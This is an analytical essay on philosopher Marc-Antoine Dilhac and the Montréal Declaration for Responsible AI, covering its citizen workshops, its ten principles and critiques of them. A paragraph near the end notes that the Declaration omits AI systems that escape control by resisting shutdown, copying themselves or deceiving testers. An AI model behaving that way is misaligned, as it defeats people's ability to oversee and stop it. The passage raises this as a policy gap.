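# Marc-Antoine Dilhac and the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence

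## Dilhac's political philosophy and the launch of the Declaration, up to November 2017

Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a political philosopher at the Université de Montréal, led the committee that developed the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a list of ten ethical principles for AI published in December 2018. Many institutions were writing such lists at the time. The Montréal team presented a short draft first, then spent most of a year discussing it with more than 500 people, including ordinary citizens, experts, trade unionists and company representatives. Dilhac directed this work with Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design. In *Démarche et méthodologie*, the part of the official report that explains the process, Dilhac and Abrassart (2018) wrote that they wanted recommendations with "strong democratic legitimacy". A rule has that kind of legitimacy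 when the people it affects had a fair part in making it, which is a demanding standard for a series of workshops. Dilhac had already largely worked out a theory over a decade of writing about how people with conflicting values can live under common rules.

Dilhac received his doctorate from the Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne in 2009. His thesis was on a theoretical framework for political toleration in democracy, according to *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, an early biographical note from Books and Ideas. He came to Montréal on a Canadian postdoctoral fellowship. According to the OECD's *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, he has directed the ethics and politics group at the Centre de recherche en éthique, a Montréal research centre, since 2013, and he held the Canada Research Chair in Public Ethics and Political Theory from 2014 to 2019.

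### Toleration without an appeal to truth

Dilhac's work starts from value pluralism, the condition of a society whose members reasonably hold different and sometimes conflicting values. Guérard de Latour and Dilhac (2013), in *Étant donné le pluralisme* ("Given Pluralism"), treated this as a feature of all social life, but one that became a philosophical problem only in contemporary democracies, where it produces deep disagreement.

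A year later Dilhac published *La tolérance, un risque pour la démocratie ?* ("Toleration: A Risk for Democracy?"), his fullest statement of how a democracy should handle that disagreement. He defines democracy there as an ideal of inclusion, in which citizens divided by ideology and culture still belong to one political society and nobody may exclude them without reasons that can be defended in public. Toleration makes this possible. He uses the term fairly narrowly, to mean disapproving of a practice but leaving it alone, which distinguishes it from respect, indifference and acceptance. A citizen may think a neighbour's religion is nonsense, as long as that opinion does not become the basis for a law.

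The book discusses many cases. *Laïcité et tolérance en démocratie*, Saada's review of the book, lists those that open the chapters: the 1925 trial of John Scopes for teaching evolution in Tennessee, the Danish cartoons of Muhammad, a French deputy who brandished a Bible in the National Assembly during the 1998 debate on civil unions, and the American dispute over how long Amish children must stay in school.

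Dilhac mainly argues against the best-known liberal case for toleration, which he traces through John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper. On this view, any of our opinions may be wrong, and open disagreement exposes errors and brings us nearer the truth, so we should let people say and believe things that we think false. Dilhac objects that this makes toleration a means of finding truth, so the same reasoning would justify intolerance if intolerance served truth more reliably.

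Daoust (2016), in *Tolérance libérale et délibération*, gives a thought experiment on this point. Marie dislikes public displays of faith but tolerates those of John, a Christian, because he might be right. She then invents a time machine, and the two visit the first century and discover that Jesus never existed. John surely still has the right to profess his faith, but someone who valued toleration only for its help in finding truth would struggle to explain why. Dilhac answers that people have a right to be wrong.

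He grounds that right in the work of the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls imagines people who must choose the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know that they will have some religion or some idea of a good life, but not which one. They are rational, in that they can find means to their ends, and reasonable, in that they care about fair terms. None of them would risk giving the state the power to suppress convictions that might turn out to be their own, so they agree on equal freedom of conscience for all. Toleration follows from that right. The argument doesn't depend on any premise about which religion or philosophy is true, so Dilhac thinks people who disagree about everything else could accept it.

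This requires citizens who argue about justice, whether as judges, deputies or ordinary voters, to give each other reasons that others could accept. Rawls calls this "public reason", and it rules out condemning a practice in law simply because one's faith condemns it. The state must also be neutral in its aims, and may not design its basic institutions to favour one view of the good life. Dilhac does not ask that its policies have neutral effects, since almost any policy makes some ways of life easier than others.

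He departs from Rawls on culture. A weekly day of rest has to fall on some day, and Sunday suits Christians better than Jews or Muslims. Dilhac therefore defends exemptions and "reasonable accommodation", which in Canadian law means relaxing a general rule where it would discriminate against someone. In *De la peur à l'intolérance*, a review of a book by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, Dilhac (2014) singled out France for its hostility to religious expression, citing its 2004 ban on conspicuous religious signs in schools and its 2010 ban on the full veil.

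Laurent de Briey, a philosopher at Namur and a longtime friendly critic, thinks the theory is inconsistent here. De Briey (2017), in *Une théorie politique et faillibiliste de la tolérance*, points out that Dilhac rejects neutrality of effects in one chapter, partly because nobody could work out how to compensate for every effect, but in the next chapter asks for compensation when the effects fall on minority cultures. De Briey also offers the best solution. People need a cultural background to form any idea of a good life, so the issue is fair access to a basic good rather than neutrality. But De Briey argues that if the state cannot avoid favouring some cultures, it should do so after open debate about what a good life is, with a provisional and non-coercive verdict at the end. Dilhac wanted to keep that question out of politics because he thought it inflames conflict and makes common rules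 impossible.

Saada's worry is more practical. Dilhac allows limits on speech that poses a manifest and imminent danger to the system of freedoms, but not on speech that merely gives offence. He never specifies what counts as such a danger, and Saada notes that French courts and officials have stretched the comparable notion of "public order" to cover symbolic harms, usually in favour of majority opinion.

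Daoust's objection matters most for the later Declaration. If the rules of deliberation tell citizens to set aside their conception of the good life, some may conclude that the outcome is already fixed and stay at home. Daoust, who does not want to return to Mill, proposes a thinner standard taken from Max Weber's account of neutrality in science. Participants must give reasons and submit them to criticism, whether or not their beliefs are true. The Montréal process ended up close to this. Dilhac and Abrassart defended mixed groups of citizens partly because such groups reason better, which is an argument about the quality of judgement and not only about rights. This seems to be a change in emphasis from the 2014 book rather than a flat contradiction, since Dilhac had allowed there that good decisions are desirable but not necessary.

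### Public ethics

The idea of public ethics connects Dilhac's work on religious toleration to his work on AI. Dilhac and Abrassart use the term for reasoning about hard collective choices, where a practice is controversial and concerns everyone as a member of society. Their example is a doctor who wonders whether to tell a patient the truth when the news could cause depression and speed up the illness. In public ethics, the question is what patients are entitled to expect from any doctor, rather than what the individual doctor's conscience allows. The answer may become part of a professional code, a statute or an audit procedure, and whoever proposes it must argue for it in terms that people with different values could accept. This requirement extends public reason, which the earlier book applied to disputes over Bibles and headscarves, to hospitals and software.

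Their AI example is Melody, a medical chatbot that offers diagnoses by phone from the symptoms a user describes. Medicine already accepts that patients should receive the information they need to decide for themselves, but Melody cannot check that the user has understood the diagnosis or how urgent it is. If Melody gets the diagnosis wrong and the user's health collapses, the responsibility could lie with the developer, the company that profits, or the body that certified the product. Nobody can settle that by examining their own conscience, because it requires an institution that assigns responsibility. A more basic question is whether to build Melody at all, since the same money could train doctors and improve access to public clinics.

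Dilhac and Abrassart argue that these choices belong to all the members of a democratic society and not to a minority, even an expert one. They give another example, an application that cures serious diseases more effectively by reading personal data without consent. Well-being and consent conflict in this case, and knowing how the software works does not tell anyone which should take priority. Reasonable people will disagree about it. Dilhac and Abrassart think experts should inform the discussion, and they go on to argue at length in the report that lay citizens are capable of taking part.

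The argument is a good case for taking authority away from experts but a weaker one for giving it to anyone in particular, since a few hundred workshop participants are also a minority. Dilhac and Abrassart were sometimes careful on this point, writing that the workshops confer "a certain" democratic legitimacy, which opens a political debate in the bodies that make law.

### Montréal in 2017

An AI boom in Dilhac's own city prompted all this. Montréal had two prominent research institutes, MILA and IVADO, and a fast-growing number of start-ups around them. Public money had contributed to the boom. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, had kept funding basic work on AI through the field's "winter", the long period when most scientists had lost interest.

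CIFAR later became a partner in the Declaration, and the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding agency, backed it from the beginning. Public bodies with an investment in the success of AI therefore also paid for the inquiry into its ethics. This does not discredit the inquiry, but it bears on which questions could be asked. Dilhac and Abrassart report that people told them directly that drawing up principles for AI amounts to endorsing it. They answered that criticism alone would neither stop innovation nor divert it, and that critics should join the deliberation and help steer innovation. This is a reasonable tactical judgement, but it fits poorly with the Melody example, where one option was not to build the thing.

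On 2 and 3 November 2017, the Université de Montréal and the Fonds de recherche du Québec held a Forum on the socially responsible development of AI at the Palais des congrès, Montréal's convention centre. The forum brought together specialists ranging from computer scientists to social scientists. Its stated aims were to open a space for public reflection, alert politicians and industry to the social effects of AI, and get the disciplines to work together. At the close, the organisers presented the preliminary version of the Declaration and launched what they called co-construction, a drafting process that combined workshops, questionnaires, written briefs and expert committees.

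The preliminary version named seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Each came with a principle, which the drafters understood as a norm for acting on that value. For example, the well-being principle calls for increasing the well-being of all sentient beings, whereas autonomy is something to respect or protect. The drafters did not rank the values, because they held that no fixed order could settle conflicts such as those between public safety and individual liberty.

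A committee of nine, none of them lay citizens, wrote the Declaration. Four worked on philosophy or ethics: Dilhac, Christine Tappolet, Martin Gibert and Peter Railton. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Joëlle Pineau were computer scientists. Vincent Gautrais came from law, Pascale Lehoux from public health, and Guillaume Chicoisne from IVADO, where he ran the scientific programmes. All but Railton, who taught at the University of Michigan, worked in Montréal. The Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* also credits Pineau as director of Facebook's AI lab in the city.

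Dilhac and Abrassart describe the draft as deliberately simple and uncontroversial, meant only to start the public process. That is a fair defence of its thinness, but a starting list still has some influence on what follows. People given seven values will mostly discuss those seven, and proposing an eighth takes more effort than commenting on one already listed. The Declaration's claim to democratic legitimacy therefore depends a good deal on whether participants could change the list and whether they did.

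### A crowded field

Other initiatives on AI ethics preceded the Montréal Declaration. In early 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a three-day conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI research and its applications. Bengio took part in the conference, and more than 1,200 researchers signed the principles. Late that year the engineers' association IEEE released the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, the work of several hundred engineers and researchers. The project most similar to Montréal's came from the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which published a report on the ethics of algorithms in December 2017 after its own participatory consultation. Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledge this precedent but claim originality for the scale of their process and its use of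 scenarios about the near future.

In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the president of the European Commission, warned that uncoordinated efforts on AI ethics could lead to "ethics shopping". Dilhac and Abrassart describe this as a kind of offshoring, in which the ethical harms of AI end up in the parts of the world with the least demanding standards. They also warn that talk of ethics could become so common that it stops meaning anything.

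Another city's declaration does not obviously help with either, and it could add to the number of declarations to choose from. In response, the team held discussions during 2018 with the Royal Society in London, the European ethics group and the European Commission's expert group on AI, and found that their guidelines were converging.

### Who did what

Accounts differ on whose project this was. The OECD profile, CIFAR's *Marc-Antoine Dilhac* and his page at Mila all credit him with "instigating" the project in 2017 and chairing its scientific committee. Their wording is nearly identical, which suggests that all three draw on one biographical note, probably his own. Dilhac was more modest in his testimony to a committee of Canada's House of Commons, published on openparliament.ca. He called the Declaration an initiative of the university, supported by the Fonds de recherche du Québec and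 CIFAR, and described a multidisciplinary working group with Bengio as one member. Robohub's *The Montreal Declaration*, a first-person article, calls the Forum "the birthplace of the declaration" and describes the work throughout as something "we" did.

Only Dilhac, Bengio and Tappolet served on both the ten-person committee that planned the Forum's programme and the nine-person committee that wrote the preliminary version. The report lists the names alphabetically and mentions no chair, but the university credits Dilhac as head of the committee that developed the Declaration. It is safe to call him the Declaration's leader, but not its author. Bengio helped draft it from the start and was later a member of the scientific team. He was also by far the best-known scientist involved, which must have helped the project get attention.

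Abrassart is on neither of the 2017 lists. He worked in design and foresight, the structured imagining of possible futures, and co-directed a university laboratory that applied it to cities. The credits list him as leader of citizen deliberation and Dilhac as a member of his working group, so Abrassart was in charge of presenting the seven values to the public.

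## How citizens and experts drafted the Declaration in 2018

Abrassart and Dilhac consulted the public on the seven values mainly through two kinds of workshop. Citizen cafés were three-hour sessions in public libraries, open to anyone. Full-day workshops brought lay citizens together with researchers, professionals, companies and trade unions. The team ran these workshops in Montréal, Québec City and, in October, Paris.

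The café adapts the "world café", a format in which people talk in small groups and change tables. The Montréal organisers kept each group of six to ten people at the same table, with a facilitator, so that the discussion could go deeper. Dilhac and Abrassart give a typical timetable: half an hour of coffee, half an hour to introduce AI, its ethical problems and the afternoon's programme, two hours at the tables, and half an hour to compare results. Participants received a booklet with the preliminary principles, a glossary and sample recommendations.

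Every table worked from a foresight scenario, a short story set in Québec in 2025. Dilhac, Abrassart and seven colleagues wrote the scenarios, and the tables used eighteen of them between February and May 2018. They covered health, the "smart city", education, policing and justice, and work. In one, Olivier learns from his phone that one of his 126 "digital twins", people with a similar health profile, has been diagnosed with depression. An algorithm advises him to work less than 40 hours a week, just when he has a contract that could make his career. In another, an algorithm gives a hacker an 80% chance of reoffending, but the judge sends her to a rehabilitation programme so new that the software has no data on it.

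The participants at each table then worked backwards from 2025 in three steps. First, they individually wrote ethical issues on sticky notes and linked them to the preliminary principles. The group discussed the issues and chose three priorities by voting with coloured stickers. Next, it proposed measures that Québec could adopt in 2018-2020, such as a law, a certificate, a training course or a new public body. Finally, it wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper from 2020 announcing one initiative, which made the group consider who would carry it out and how long that would take.

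### The self-driving car table

Dilhac and Abrassart describe in detail one café table, at which eight citizens met in a Montréal library. The citizens were interested in new technology, and they cycled and walked with their families.

Their scenario takes place in a pilot zone covering two Montréal boroughs, where self-driving cars travel at 25 km/h, or at 50 km/h on a few main roads behind safety barriers. Some cyclists resent losing the street to the barriers. They protest by throwing themselves in front of the cars, because they know that the "altruistic" software puts the interests of the greatest number ahead of the passenger's. But Robin, a computer scientist, has secretly reset his partner Samia's car to protect her first. When a cyclist, Laurène, crosses the barrier in front of it, the car does not react as she expects, and she is seriously injured.

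The sticky notes went well beyond the accident. Would people become too dependent on the cars? Would planners lay out roads differently in poor and rich districts? Could someone trace everybody's journeys, or hack a whole fleet? None of the seven values covered hacking, so the group proposed an extra principle of security. After about 45 minutes of discussion it chose its three priorities:

- the ease of hacking a centralised traffic system
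- social exclusion, for example if cars ran on different settings for poor neighbourhoods and for VIPs
- the loss of spontaneity and freedom of movement.

The group's six proposals included a course in collective vigilance, modelled on the driving licence, and a committee of several parties with real power to decide how to handle accidents and injustices. The front page, dated 13 March 2020, announced the first workshop on "autonomous mobility literacy". Québec's public libraries would teach people how to use the cars, how the algorithms' settings work and how to take part in the city's decision-making committee.

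Dilhac and Abrassart were pleased that the group raised justice and autonomy. Much of the debate on self-driving cars had concentrated on crashes, as in the Moral Machine, an MIT experiment in which people choose whom a car should spare. They call the group's priorities original, which is a bit generous, since the scenario's writers had already listed the fair sharing of public space among the issues it raises. But the story contains nothing about different settings for rich and poor, or about spontaneous trips, so those ideas seem to be the group's own.

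### Are citizens competent to judge?

Two old objections are raised against consulting the public on technical questions. One is that ordinary people don't know enough. The other is populism, where demagogues play on people's prejudices and the result may be unreasonable or even tyrannical towards minorities. Dilhac and Abrassart accept that individuals are biased, but they point out that experts are too, and tend to be overconfident about the future of their own field. They think a group can overcome individual bias under four conditions.

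The first condition is diversity of social background, gender, age and ethnic origin, so that each person brings a different view of the problem. The second is good information beforehand, without which a discussion may amplify individual mistakes. The third is moderation, because people favour opinions that confirm their own and groups tend to drift towards a more extreme version of their initial view. A facilitator or an unexpected event in the scenario can help with this. The fourth is repetition. The organisers must hold many small meetings, because none of this works in a crowd.

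Their example of drift is a group that starts out wary of AI and ends up hostile to it. An enthusiastic group would presumably become more enthusiastic, and an afternoon about AI is likely to attract enthusiasts. Ethicists were to clarify the issues and tell participants which of their arguments were mistaken or biased. That is fine for factual errors, but in a dispute over values the ethicist's view is also just an opinion.

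Dilhac and Abrassart support their case for groups with a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a group decides by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right gets closer to certainty as the group grows.

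If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. This rises to about 75% with 11 voters and about 98% with 101. When each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three voters and about 25% with 11.

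Dilhac and Abrassart admit that people at a workshop table talk to each other, which breaks the independence condition. They answer that a well-run discussion raises each person's accuracy above one half, and that many small groups can make up for the lack of one large group. A sensible way to read this is to treat each table as a single voter. Fifteen independent tables, each right 60% of the time, would produce a correct majority about 79% of the time.

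The tables weren't independent either. They all had the same seven values and the same kind of booklet, and their scenarios came from the same nine authors. If the starting text framed a problem badly, every table would repeat the mistake, and fifteen tables that always make the same mistake are no more reliable than one. Also, the theorem is about majority votes, whereas the drafters read the results and wrote a synthesis.

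Even with perfect independence, the theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether hackers could take over a fleet of cars has one, at least roughly, but there may be no correct choice between well-being and consent in a case like the application that reads personal data to cure diseases. If reasonable people can disagree about that choice, it is unclear what it would mean for 60% of them to be right.

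A better argument for the workshops, and one that doesn't rely on Condorcet, is that different people notice different things. Two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, ran their own shorter cafés outside the libraries. At one of them, at the Maison d'Haïti in April 2018, secondary-school pupils and pensioners discussed a smart refrigerator. They talked about cooking as something people do for each other, and about the "touch of love" in a meal. According to Dilhac and Abrassart, no other consultation on the same scenario had brought this up.

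### Who took part

The usual figure for participation, more than 500 people in about fifteen workshops, is imprecise. The June interim report, Université de Montréal's *Bilan des délibérations citoyennes de la Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable* (2018), already gave both numbers for three months of work. Dilhac and Abrassart repeat them in the final report, once as the total for three months and once as the total for February to October. Yet the team had held more sessions in the autumn, including the Paris day and a retreat where about 50 union officials and employees discussed the future of work, according to Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities*. The 500 also include experts and representatives of interested organisations, so the number of lay citizens was lower.

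Men and women took part in nearly equal numbers, though the chart showing the split, 122 to 105, covers less than half of the participants. The chart is unchanged from June, so it leaves out anyone who first came in the autumn. Dilhac and Abrassart add that a large majority of participants had post-secondary education and were aged 19 to 34.

Recruitment probably explains much of this. University faculties and research centres contacted people who already developed or used AI. The partners advertised to the general public on social media and their websites, but the efforts of the individual libraries mattered most. Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* also lists a workshop held in one of the university's undergraduate courses on ethics and domestic security.

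The Montréal cafés were open to anyone who came, whereas the organisers of a citizens' assembly usually draw names by lot and then balance the group by age, sex and education to resemble the population. Drawing lots also reaches people who would never go to a library event about AI. Open attendance is cheaper and quicker, and works well enough for collecting ideas, but nobody can infer from the results what Quebecers in general would have concluded. By the team's own standard of diversity, the workshops did well on gender and badly on education.

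Some tables barely included the public. At the second table that Dilhac and Abrassart describe in detail, nearly ten researchers and specialists sat with one lay citizen, who had already been to a library café. They discussed a logistics company that might cut a third of its jobs. Their front page announced a $2 billion insurance fund for retraining, paid for by productivity gains from AI.

### From seven values to ten principles

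People could also answer an online questionnaire or send in a written brief, and the team held round tables with experts. Committees of researchers and professionals then analysed and developed the workshop material. Dilhac and Abrassart say that the committees stayed faithful to the workshops' proposals, but that the Declaration is not a plain record of what people said there.

The full official report, Université de Montréal's *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (2018), credits eighteen people with writing the final text. Nine of them had written the preliminary version. The nine newcomers were also academics, and the list includes no lay citizens or trade unionists.

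Several changes to the seven values came from the participants' discussions. Participants had discussed justice both as protection from discrimination and as a fair share of the benefits of AI, and the final text has separate principles of diversity and equity. They kept returning to whether they could trust AI systems to work reliably, and this became a principle of prudence. That principle also addresses the worry about security raised by participants at the car table, by requiring systems to be tested before they go on the market.

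Participants also wanted to understand how algorithms reach decisions. The team first listed this as a possible principle of transparency, and later as one of explicability or justifiability. The drafters finally put it under democratic participation. Under this principle, designers must be able to understand how their systems work, and the people affected by a decision should get the reasons for it in language they can follow.

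The origin of the principle on sustainable development is less clear. Participants raised the environmental impact of AI, but the team wrote in June that the scenarios had barely touched on the environment. The final principle demands "strong" ecological sustainability. The drafters probably supplied this technical term, which refers to the view that manufactured capital cannot make up for lost natural resources.

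Some of the solidarity principle's content came up in the workshops, although solidarity was not among the new principles suggested there. Participants in every sector asked for good human contact between professionals and the people they serve, which the team recorded under well-being. The solidarity principle accordingly opposes using AI to replace people in tasks that depend on this contact.

Participants ranked knowledge among their priorities, alongside well-being and justice and behind responsibility, autonomy and privacy. The drafters removed it as a separate principle and spread parts of it, such as digital literacy and open research, across the others. They kept democracy, which does not appear in that ranking. The drafters may have had good reasons of their own for both decisions, but Dilhac and Abrassart explain only that the selection aimed at coverage, balance and coherence,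 and that no formula exists for making it.

The team's summary of what participants wanted also changed. In the June summary, most participants wanted a human to make the final decision, whatever the application. In the December summary, they wanted this only "when fundamental interests are at stake". The June summary also said that a large majority wanted to prevent monopolies, and possibly to limit companies' influence through more coercive legal measures. By December, the team had removed the coercive measures from that sentence. The autumn sessions could explain some of these changes, and legal provisions remained on the list of three measures that every table had agreed on. Still, the two summaries cover largely the same workshops, and both edits make the participants sound more moderate.

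Participants changed the list of values. The academics who had written the first list, joined by nine colleagues, decided which changes to keep.

### Was the process opaque?

Jennifer Raso, who teaches law at McGill University, calls the consultations "distinctly opaque" in *Responsible AI* (2024), an article in the *McGill Law Journal*. She asks who exactly took part, what they discussed, what information the consultation's leaders received and how far participants could dissent. She adds that information about the participants is not easily available.

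On the factual questions she is at least partly wrong. The official report lists more than 200 participants who agreed to be named, and it contains the timetables, the full text of five scenarios and step-by-step accounts of two tables. But it doesn't give the participants' occupations, so a reader can't easily tell who was a lay citizen, and seven of the eighteen drafters are among those listed. The organisers also wrote the accounts of the tables, and presumably picked two that had gone well.

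Raso's question about dissent is harder to answer. Participants could propose a missing principle, as the car table did. Dilhac and Abrassart also report that several participants attacked the idea that technology can organise society rationally, and that others doubted whether governments would regulate something so profitable. But the exercise ended with an initiative for the responsible deployment of AI in Québec, so someone who thought Québec shouldn't deploy a system at all had no obvious place to say so on the front page. The accounts of the two tables include the winning priorities but not who disagreed with them, or why.

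Raso also suggests that the team avoided conflict because it lacked specialists in race, disability and media studies and in science and technology studies, fields that have long criticised technological systems. She quotes Bengio's 2018 claim that "all forms of expertise were included". The credits support Raso. Eleven of the eighteen drafters worked in philosophy, computer science or law, and none is listed under the fields she names, although the wider research team included a doctoral student in communication. Yet the organisers took part of their method, the "hybrid forum" of experts and lay people, from a book by Michel Callon, a leading figure in science and technology studies, and two colleagues.

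## The ten principles, their use and their critics since December 2018

The Université de Montréal and the Fonds de recherche du Québec unveiled the final Montréal Declaration on 4 December 2018, according to the university's press release, *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018). The Montréal Declaration (2018) has ten principles, up from seven in the preliminary version, with 62 numbered clauses under them. Most clauses concern artificial intelligence systems (AIS), a term that covers any computing system using AI algorithms.

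The clauses vary a lot in precision. Clause 1.1 requires AIS to help people improve their living conditions, health and working conditions. This goal is uncontroversial but hard to check. Other clauses are precise enough for an inspector to test. The table gives the most specific requirement under each principle.

| Principle | Most specific requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Well-being | Using AIS should not add to stress, anxiety or a sense of digital harassment (1.5) |
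| 2. Respect for autonomy | Developers must not create dependency by capturing attention, or by imitating humans in a confusing way (2.6) |
| 3. Protection of privacy and intimacy | AIS should offer people the option to disconnect at regular intervals (3.3) |
| 4. Solidarity | AIS development should not encourage cruelty towards robots that resemble people or animals (4.5) |
| 5. Democratic participation | Users should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a chatbot or a person (5.9) |
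| 6. Equity | Working conditions must be acceptable at every stage, from mining to data processing and recycling (6.4) |
| 7. Diversity and inclusion | Each category of service must offer a variety of AIS, to prevent de facto monopolies (7.6) |
| 8. Prudence | AIS must meet strict reliability and security requirements before release, even if they are free (8.3) |
| 9. Responsibility | Human beings must always make the decision to kill (9.3) |
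| 10. Sustainable development | Makers of hardware must aim for the least electronic waste and provide for repair and recycling (10.2) |

Some of the Declaration comes directly from Dilhac's earlier philosophy. Clause 2.3 forbids public institutions to use AI systems to promote or discredit a particular conception of the good life, which is the state neutrality of his 2014 book. The preamble is less neutral, because it rests on a "common belief" that people strive to fulfil their potential by freely exercising their emotional, moral and intellectual capacities. Someone whose ideal is obedience to a religious tradition might not share that belief.

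A short guide explains how to read the principles. They have no fixed ranking, though one may weigh more than another in a given situation. Readers must interpret them consistently so that they don't conflict. As a general rule, each principle applies only up to the point where another begins to apply. The whole text is open to revision as technology and knowledge change.

In 2019, Dilhac gave an example of weighing principles against each other when he testified to the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons. In the testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he said that privacy is generally a matter of human dignity, but that it may count for less in medicine if using the data improves patients' health and each patient consents. These conditions settle the earlier case of the application that cures diseases by reading personal data without consent, because it fails the second one.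 The general rule that privacy stops where well-being begins would not have settled it, because the rule doesn't define that boundary.

### Melody under the ten principles

Some of the Declaration's clauses apply easily to Melody, the chatbot that offers medical diagnoses by phone. Users must be able to recognise Melody as a chatbot (5.9), and its makers must test it before release and open the tests to public authorities (8.3). The makers must not require users to give up control of their health data in return for the service (3.6). Melody's diagnoses should be justifiable in language the user understands (5.2), but no clause requires anyone to check that the user has understood, which was Dilhac and Abrassart's concern.

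Clause 9.2 is harder to apply. It requires a human being to make the final decision, if time and circumstances permit, where a decision affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation. If telling a man that his chest pain is harmless counts as such a decision, a doctor has to approve it, and Melody loses much of its advantage. If the relevant decision is the man's own choice about whether to go to hospital, Melody can operate without a doctor. But that decision must be "free and informed", and a man who has misunderstood his diagnosis is not informed. Both readings are coherent, and the reading guide requires only coherence.

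Whether to build Melody depends on what care patients would get without it. Clause 4.3 opposes replacing people in work that requires good human relationships, while 1.4 lets a system cause some "ill-being" if this achieves greater well-being than people could attain otherwise. Melody probably fails if the money would have paid for more doctors, and passes if the patient would have had no care. This is a budget question, and 5.6 gives citizens a say in the objectives and limits of important AIS, but only public ones. Citizens could therefore deliberate about a Melody run by the health service but not about one sold by a company.

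### Open research and restricted release

Under clause 5.10, AI research should remain open and accessible to all. Clause 5.3 gives the relevant public authorities and "stakeholders" access to the code of every algorithm, public or private, so that they can check it. But under clause 8.2, it is prudent to restrict public access to an algorithm when its misuse is highly likely and would endanger public health or safety.

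Clauses 5.3 and 8.2 are reasonably compatible, since a regulator can inspect code that the developer doesn't publish. The term "stakeholders" is the weak point because it could include competitors or campaign groups, and a restriction becomes less effective as more people get the code. For code that public authorities use to make decisions, clause 5.5 includes an exception for dangerous algorithms. Clause 5.10 has no exception, so readers have to infer one from the rule that each principle limits the others.

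The bigger problem is that 8.2 recommends restricting an algorithm only when its misuse is both dangerous and highly probable, which is the wrong test for rare disasters. Suppose one algorithm has a 90% chance of a misuse that kills 10 people, and another has a 1% chance of a misuse that kills 100,000. The expected deaths are 9 for the first and 1,000 for the second, yet 8.2 recommends restricting only the first. The prudence principle itself is broad enough to cover the second, because it requires everyone involved in AI development to anticipate harm as far as possible. But a developer who wanted to publish the second algorithm could cite 8.2, and the Declaration doesn't name anyone else to estimate the probability of misuse.

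### Responsibility, killing and control

Suppose Melody passes all its tests and still misses a heart attack. Under clause 9.1, only human beings can be responsible for decisions that stem from an AI system's recommendations. Under clause 9.5, it is not reasonable to blame the people who developed or used a system for harm it causes if it is proven reliable and was used as intended.

The clauses are logically consistent, because 9.1 rules out blaming the machine but doesn't guarantee that there will always be a person to blame. Together, though, they allow harm for which nobody is responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Such cases need not be rare. If Melody advises 99% of its users correctly, it still misleads 1,000 out of every 100,000.

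This is defensible if someone compensates the victims. Québec, for instance, compensates people injured by vaccines regardless of who was at fault. No clause in the Declaration provides for such compensation, although clause 4.6, which favours a more equitable sharing of risks, could support it.

Clauses 9.1 and 9.5 conflict when a doctor follows Melody's advice and the patient dies. Clause 9.1 makes the doctor responsible if we describe the death as the result of the doctor's decision, but 9.5 excuses the doctor, as a user, if we describe it as harm done by the AIS. Whether the doctor is responsible shouldn't depend on which description we choose. It also depends on what counts as "reliable", for which the Declaration sets no threshold.

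Clause 9.3, on killing, is much firmer than 9.2 because it has no exception for urgent cases, so an army couldn't plead that it had no time to involve a human. But it doesn't define "decision", so it is debatable whether an officer who launches a drone that then picks its own targets has decided to kill.

Governments have been slow to get even this far. They began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014 and still had no treaty ten years later. Among other things, they disagreed about whether any rules should be binding.

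The Declaration has no clause on AI systems that escape human control, for example by resisting shutdown, copying themselves or deceiving the people who test them. Clause 5.7 requires that people can always verify that AI systems do what they were programmed to do, and 9.4 makes people responsible if they negligently let an AI system commit an offence. These clauses help people detect a problem and assign blame, but neither requires that anyone be able to stop the system. The Asilomar principles of 2017 had already called for strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves. Montréal's scenarios were about phones, cars, courts and jobs in 2025, which may be why the Declaration omits the subject.

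Dilhac and Abrassart wrote that it would be unreasonable to present the Declaration as final, and they wanted a permanent institution to run further rounds of deliberation. Even so, the ten principles appear to have kept their 2018 wording, which a guide published in English in October 2025 still reproduces.

### Signatures and conduct

By November 2021, 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations had signed. The number of organisations has since risen to 306, according to the Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*. The signatories featured on the Declaration's list are mostly from Québec and include the City of Montréal, McGill University, the university hospital CHUM and the province's financial regulator, the AMF. None of those featured is a large technology company. One signatory organisation, in Morocco, is listed only as "Prof", which suggests that the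 entry requirements aren't very strict.

No one checks whether signatories follow the Declaration, so their number measures goodwill more than conduct. In *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (2023), Alexandre Bretel, a doctoral student from Grenoble, reports contacting nearly 150 signatory organisations and interviewing about ten to find out what signing had changed. Those that replied were probably the more enthusiastic ones, and Dilhac was among the study's supervisors, so any bias in the results should favour the Declaration.

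The findings from interviews with signatories are not very flattering. Many organisations had signed the Declaration as a general charter of ethics, though they had little to do with computing. Some signatories said their interest came from experiences of harassment, bereavement, plagiarism or identity theft. Interviewees often treated "responsibility" as a synonym for ethics in general. At one organisation, the engineers delegated responsibility to an ethicist who supervised the project from design to market. This was thorough, but it seems to conflict with the principle against lessening people's responsibility. The same interview included the remark that ethicists regulate new technologies for longer and longer because organisations find this cheaper and more flexible than law.

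Bretel concludes that organisations working on AI care about responsibility but are still learning what it involves. He did not compare what any of them did before and after signing, so the study can't show whether the Declaration changed their behaviour.

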